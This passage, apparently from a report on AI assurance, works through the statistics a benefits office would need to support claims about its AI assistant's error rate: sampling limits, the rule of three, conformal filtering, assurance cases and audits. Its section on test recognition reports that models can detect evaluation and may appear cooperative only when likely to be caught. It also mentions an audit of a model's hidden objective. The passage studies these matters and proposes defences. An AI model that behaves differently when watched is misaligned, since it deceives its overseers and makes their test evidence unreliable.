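| Maximum rate | None, since 4% is an estimate | Fewer than 3 in 100 |
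| Conditions of use | Whatever happened that week | Written questions in English, the current version of the assistant and an up-to-date handbook |
| Confidence | Not stated | 95% |
| Who checked | Not stated | Officers outside the project, with the ombudsman's staff re-marking part of the sample |

The claim needs to state its conditions because otherwise the office could keep repeating it after adding a benefit that the sample never covered. It also needs to name the checkers so that readers know whether the project's own engineers marked the answers. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were at the limit, the checkers would get a result this good at most 5% of the time.

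The closer the true error rate is to the limit, the more answers the office has to mark to show that the rate is below it. After checks by reviewers and the judge, about 1.8% of sent answers are still wrong. If a sample shows the same rate, the office has to mark about 600 answers to show that the true rate is below 3%, but about 13,000 to show that it is below 2%. At 500 answers a week, marking 13,000 takes half a year.

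### The rule of three

Some failures are so serious that the office would want to find none at all. Suppose it worries about answers that tell claimants they have no right to appeal when they do. Officers mark n random answers and find no such failure. If a share p of all answers has this fault, the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. Taking logarithms gives

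n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It shows how quickly the work grows as the limit falls:

| Clean answers | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 500 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 1 week |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 60 weeks |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | More than 11 years |

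Marking 30,000 answers at three minutes each takes 1,500 hours. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and the office would then need some 47,000 answers to support the same claim. The assistant also needs a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of producing 30,000 answers without a failure.

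These figures assume that officers recognise every failure they read. If they catch only a share c, a clean record limits c × p rather than p, and the upper bound on p becomes 3/(c × n). With a catch rate of 70%, finding no failures in 30,000 answers supports a bound of only about 1 in 7,000. In a test with planted errors, the office estimated the catch rate at between 60% and 78%. At 60%, the bound rises to 1 in 6,000.

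The office could use the LLM judge to look for this failure instead of spending a year on marking, but the result would depend on an assumption about how often the judge flags it. The judge grades all 20,000 drafts a week, and reviewers already read the ones it flags. If the judge flags 80% of these failures and reviewers recognise 70% of those, together they catch 56%. Three weeks without a confirmed failure would then support a claim that at most about 1 in 11,000 drafts has the failure. But the office measured the 80% on ordinary errors and may never have seen this failure. If the judge flags only 1% of these failures, the same three weeks support a limit of only about 1 in 140. To test the assumption, the office would have to plant many varied examples of the failure.

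### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software met the strictest safety requirements. One requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure.

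Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer has no other evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the observer should expect

probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has a one-half chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. For it to have an even chance of running for a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first need to see it run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one computer.

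The same formula works for answers. After 30,000 clean answers, the chance that next week's 20,000 will all be free of the failure is 30,000/50,000, or 60%. This is consistent with the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 1 failure in 10,000 answers. At that rate, 20,000 answers would contain two failures on average, so a service this busy could still have one every few days.

An observer with good reasons to trust the program could start with more confidence, but a short test would add little to that confidence. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours, must essentially believe this before the test begins.

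Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

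Even if two checks work in entirely different ways, they tend to fail on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses were unrelated, 9% of errors would get past both. But suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 55%. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but about 15% of errors get past both. An office that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate that share by about two-fifths.

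In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a newsletter article looking back on the 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the lowest failure rate anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They reject the common reading that nobody can show a rate below some fixed figure, such as 1 in 10,000. Cheaper computers have made much longer tests possible, but doubts about the test itself then matter more, including whether the software that checks the results is right. The benefits office faces the same difficulty when it uses an LLM judge to extend its record. However, it needs far less reliability than an aircraft does, and six weeks of marking could support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if officers recognise the failure.

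### What survives an update

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same, but the office keeps changing the assistant. A random sample of last year's answers supports a claim about next month's answers only if the model, its instructions, the handbook and the questions remain similar enough.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that even a small repair to safety-critical software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. They add that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody can calculate how much of the software's record from before the repair still applies.

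On this view, each version of the assistant needs its own record. If the office changes the assistant every four weeks, it will have at most 2,000 marked answers for each version, and the strongest possible claim is about 1 in 670. With an update every 13 weeks, it is about 1 in 2,200. Even a small change can matter. One line added to Claude Code's instructions measurably reduced its quality, and weeks of internal testing had missed the problem.

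The office can keep using some of its old evidence by running the new version on questions whose answers officers have already marked. Suppose it has 30,000 such questions, and software finds that the new answer has the same meaning as the old one in 95% of cases. Officers then need to read only the other 1,500 answers, which takes 75 hours instead of the 1,500 hours needed to read all 30,000.

This method works only while the stored questions resemble current ones and the rules behind the old answers still apply. The comparison software must also detect a single missing "not". If officers check 300 of the supposedly unchanged pairs and find no differences, up to 1% of those pairs could still differ, by the rule of three. The method can carry over a claim about common errors, but not a claim that the error rate is 1 in 10,000.

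### Conformal guarantees

Another approach is to change the answers until their error rate meets a target. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this by deleting the claims with the lowest confidence scores. They set the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to choose a threshold and guarantees how often that threshold will work on similar new cases.

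The software splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. People then label the claims in a calibration set as true or false. For each calibration answer, the software finds the threshold that would have removed every false claim. If an answer's only false claim scored 0.7, for example, its threshold is 0.7, and the filter must remove claims that score 0.7 or less.

Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and the office wants at least 90% of filtered answers to contain no false claim. The software sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. If a new answer comes from the same source as the others, the threshold it needs is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that the chosen threshold is high enough. In general, for n calibration answers and a permitted error rate α, the software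 uses the threshold in position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee holds for any language model and any scoring method. A bad method makes the filter delete more true claims, but the error rate still meets the target. The important assumption is exchangeability, which means the new case and the calibration cases could swap places without changing any probabilities. In practice, future questions and answers have to resemble past ones.

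The method still needs large samples. With n labelled answers, it cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 of them. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the office might have drawn, so the error rate with its actual set could be above the limit.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections, and labelled the claims themselves. On biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, while the filter removed around half of the claims. On questions people typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed about a quarter of the claims. The results had a standard deviation of about nine points across random splits of the data, partly because each half of a split had only 25 answers.

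The guarantee holds on average across all questions and can fail for particular groups of them. If a fifth of the benefits office's questions are hard, an overall rate of 90% could combine 97% on easy questions with 62% on hard ones. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that the ordinary method met its target less often in AI-written biographies of people with rarely viewed Wikipedia pages. Their version sets thresholds that meet the target within each group the user specifies, which for the biographies meant keeping fewer claims about obscure people and more about famous ones.

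A strict target can remove most of an answer. When Cherian and colleagues applied a 90% target to medical answers, filtering with a standard confidence score kept an average of 24% of the claims, and filtering with a better score kept 39%. They therefore also let the guaranteed probability vary between answers. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. A claimant might prefer the fuller answer, but a 63% chance that it contains no false claim is a weak basis for a decision about money.

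Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption of similarity fails in systems that, like the benefits assistant, answer from supplied documents. When they set the threshold using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to a different model's answers, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Changing the model breaks the assumption, so the office would need new calibration labels after an upgrade.

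In a further test, they replaced between a tenth and a half of the true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored factuality, but it also made the threshold stricter, which left many more answers empty. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual. If 30 of 100 answers are empty and the system reports 90% factuality, 60 of the 70 answers with content, or 86%, are free of false claims.

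Their work also gives the technique some practical support, because small entailment models scored claims at least as well as large language models with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends the filter to systems that search several times before answering, but the same trade-off remains between reliability and how much of the answer is kept.

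For the benefits office, the greatest danger is that the filter removes something the claimant needs. Suppose an answer correctly explains a heating grant and gives the closing date, but the filter deletes the date because its confidence score is low. Only true statements remain, so the answer counts as a success under the guarantee. Under the office's rule, however, it is now wrong because it omits a deadline. The guarantee also depends on the labels. If officers used an outdated handbook to mark the calibration set, outdated claims will count as true. Conformal methods can certify how often filtered answers contain no claim that the labellers would call false, on questions like those in the calibration set. The office still has to check for omissions and sample new answers to see whether the questions still resemble that set.

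### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Its author divides the main claim into smaller ones, then gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. If the benefits office claimed that fewer than 3 in 100 of the answers it sends are wrong, it would have to argue that its sample was random, that officers recognise errors, that the handbook is up to date and that the assistant has not changed since the test.

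Some safety regulators and buyers prefer this approach to a list of compulsory practices because it requires evidence about the particular system. It also helps an outsider find the weakest point. For example, an ombudsman who doubts that officers recognise errors can ask for the results of the planted-error test.

The case does not create evidence, though, and a long document can hide a weak assumption. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle assumptions, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever one is false. Suppose the office shows that at most 1 in 10,000 answers is seriously wrong when the handbook page is up to date, but 1 in 500 answers relies on an outdated page. The total could then be as high as

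1/10,000 + 1/500 = 0.21%, or about 1 in 480

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the handbook, so a better procedure for updating its pages could improve the claim a great deal, but more testing of the assistant would barely help.

Engineers often informally combine different kinds of evidence, such as a clean test record and a supplier's good reputation. Littlewood and Strigini think that combining evidence rigorously would justify somewhat stronger claims, but not claims of the lowest failure rates. Approval of an assurance case shows that a reviewer found its argument and evidence convincing, but the author may still have overlooked a way for the system to fail.

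### Independent audit

An audit is useful only if the ombudsman's staff check answers themselves as well as reading the office's reports. They should draw their own random sample of answers from the complete log, mark it without seeing the officers' verdicts, and compare the number of logged answers with the number of messages sent. Without that comparison, the office could leave bad answers out of the log unnoticed.

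Auditors face the same sampling limits as the office. If they re-mark 200 answers that officers passed and find no errors, up to 1.5% of the passed answers could still be wrong. An audit of that size could expose careless marking but not confirm a very low failure rate.

Auditors also need access to the right material. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. An auditor of the benefits office may be able to see the handbook and the log but not the supplier's model or server records. Privacy law can restrict access further, because logs contain personal data.

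One participant in the NIST workshops complained that outside evaluations are often one-off events. An audit certifies only what the auditors examined, so an audit in March does not cover a new model that the office installs in April. To cover the new model, the auditors would have to return or receive a regular sample.

### Standards and certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems, including responsibilities, risk assessment and continual improvement. An organisation can ask an outside body to certify that it complies. Certification can make it more likely that the office keeps logs, records changes and names someone to act on an alarm, all of which help support an assurance claim.

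The certificate covers the management system and does not set a maximum error rate for the assistant. Two offices could comply while one sends wrong answers to 2% of claimants and the other to 10%. An ombudsman should therefore treat the certificate as evidence that the office has a process for finding and handling errors, and ask separately for the results.

In principle, experience could show how much a good process is worth. If every one of n similar projects that used a method has met its target, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no other information should give the next project this chance of success:

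(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, the chance of another success is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% risk of failure. Even this estimate holds only if the new project closely resembles the old ones and someone recorded whether the old ones met their targets.

Older safety standards show how hard it is to collect such a record. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends stricter practices for more critical software. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that its users still did not agree on what following those practices proved about a system's reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical category, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Some engineers reject all numerical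 claims about software faults because they think such claims waste money and encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a calculation is useful even if it reveals low confidence.

### What NIST found missing

The gaps that Rao and colleagues collected at NIST affect every part of an assurance claim. The most basic gap is a lack of trusted methods and standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and they did not know which commercial tools had been assessed. The literature review found similar complaints, including one that ISO standards and the EU's AI Act define "AI systems" differently. Two offices that both claim an error rate below 3% may therefore have measured different things. An office can partly compensate for this by publishing its sampling method and its rule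 for what counts as an error alongside its results.

The conditions of use are hard to state because developers, hosting companies and the organisations that use a model each hold only part of the information about it. A developer may not know what its customers do with the model, and a customer may not know what the developer has changed. Staff may also use AI services through personal accounts that nobody monitors. The benefits office could require its supplier to announce changes and keep old versions available, although a small customer may have little bargaining power.

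Human checking is hard to scale up as fast as use of the system grows. Participants asked how human labelling should work alongside LLM judges, and one work that Rao and colleagues cite warns that people may be unable to keep up with an AI system's speed and complexity. Random sampling makes it easier to measure ordinary error rates, because 500 marked answers give almost the same margin of error whether the office sends 20,000 answers a week or 200,000. It helps less with rare failures. If 1 in 10,000 answers contains a serious failure, the larger service would produce about 20 a week instead of two, and the office might need a stricter limit and a much larger sample.

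The remaining gap is that the intervals on the office's dashboard account only for sampling error. They leave out uncertainty about whether the labels are correct, whether the sample was selected at random and what effect an update has had. These are harder to quantify, and no standard formula covers them all, so the office should list them beside the interval.

### When a model can recognise a test

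Test results are weaker evidence if a model behaves differently during tests than in ordinary use. Rao and colleagues refer to cases in which models detected that someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they do this. Other works in their review describe the more worrying possibility that a model could appear cooperative when it is likely to be caught and pursue other goals when it is not. Several workshop participants wanted to know how to monitor for this.

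These reports concern advanced models in general, and NIST did not run tests of its own. They show that models can recognise a test, but not how much this changes the error rate of an assistant that answers benefits questions. Error rates in testing and in real use could also differ without any deception, because test questions are often tidier than real ones and a model may respond to tidy questions more carefully.

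The office can protect itself by relying mainly on random samples of live answers. When the assistant writes a live answer, nothing shows whether officers will later mark it, so the assistant cannot improve only the marked ones. The fixed daily questions and the tests before release lack this protection. The office can make them harder to recognise as tests by using real messages, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, and sending them through the same software as claimants' questions. If the assistant then does better on test questions than on live ones of the same type and difficulty, the office should stop using the test to support its claims until it knows why.

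Live sampling provides evidence only after claimants have received the answers, and it provides little evidence about situations that have not yet occurred. A model that behaves badly only during a rare emergency could pass every weekly sample until one occurs.

### How much assurance is enough

One view is that several imperfect checks are enough when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. Cherian and colleagues accept some false claims in tasks such as suggesting holiday ideas. Littlewood and Strigini note that a moderately reliable machine can reduce risk if it replaces people who often make mistakes, and give robotic surgery as a possible example. The benefits office should therefore measure its officers' error rate before the assistant replaces them. If officers give wrong answers to 5% of questions about heating grants and the assistant gives wrong answers to 2%, demanding proof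 that its error rate is no more than 1 in 10,000 would leave claimants worse off.

This argument depends on someone noticing the error in time to reverse it. A wrong office address is easy to correct once the claimant goes there and discovers the mistake, but a claimant who wrongly believes that they cannot appeal may never contact the office again.

Others hold that some uses should wait for stronger evidence. Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices when nobody can show that a system meets its safety requirement: use it with limited confidence, do not use it, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard setting a less strict requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by stretching the evidence. In the benefits office, managers or elected officials should therefore decide openly how many wrongly lost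 appeals are tolerable.

While the office waits, claimants may spend weeks in a queue for an officer, and some evidence comes only from use. The office can gather some of that evidence by having the assistant draft answers about appeals while officers continue to write the ones that claimants receive. With 1,000 such questions a week, three weeks without a serious failure would support a claim that no more than 1 in 1,000 answers fails seriously, and no claimant would have depended on the drafts. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take 30 weeks without a serious failure, using the same version throughout.

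The office can also change the service so that it needs less assurance. British nuclear industry guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a simple program could add the official paragraph on appeal rights and deadlines to every answer about a decision. Claimants would then see the correct rule even if the assistant got it wrong, although two conflicting statements could still confuse them.

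Green's warning that human oversight can become a false comfort also applies to assurance claims. If nobody has measured what share of errors a reviewer catches, the reviewer adds an unknown amount of protection, which the office cannot count in an assurance claim. The office has good reason to keep its reviewers, but it should not use their presence to justify a limit that its evidence does not support.
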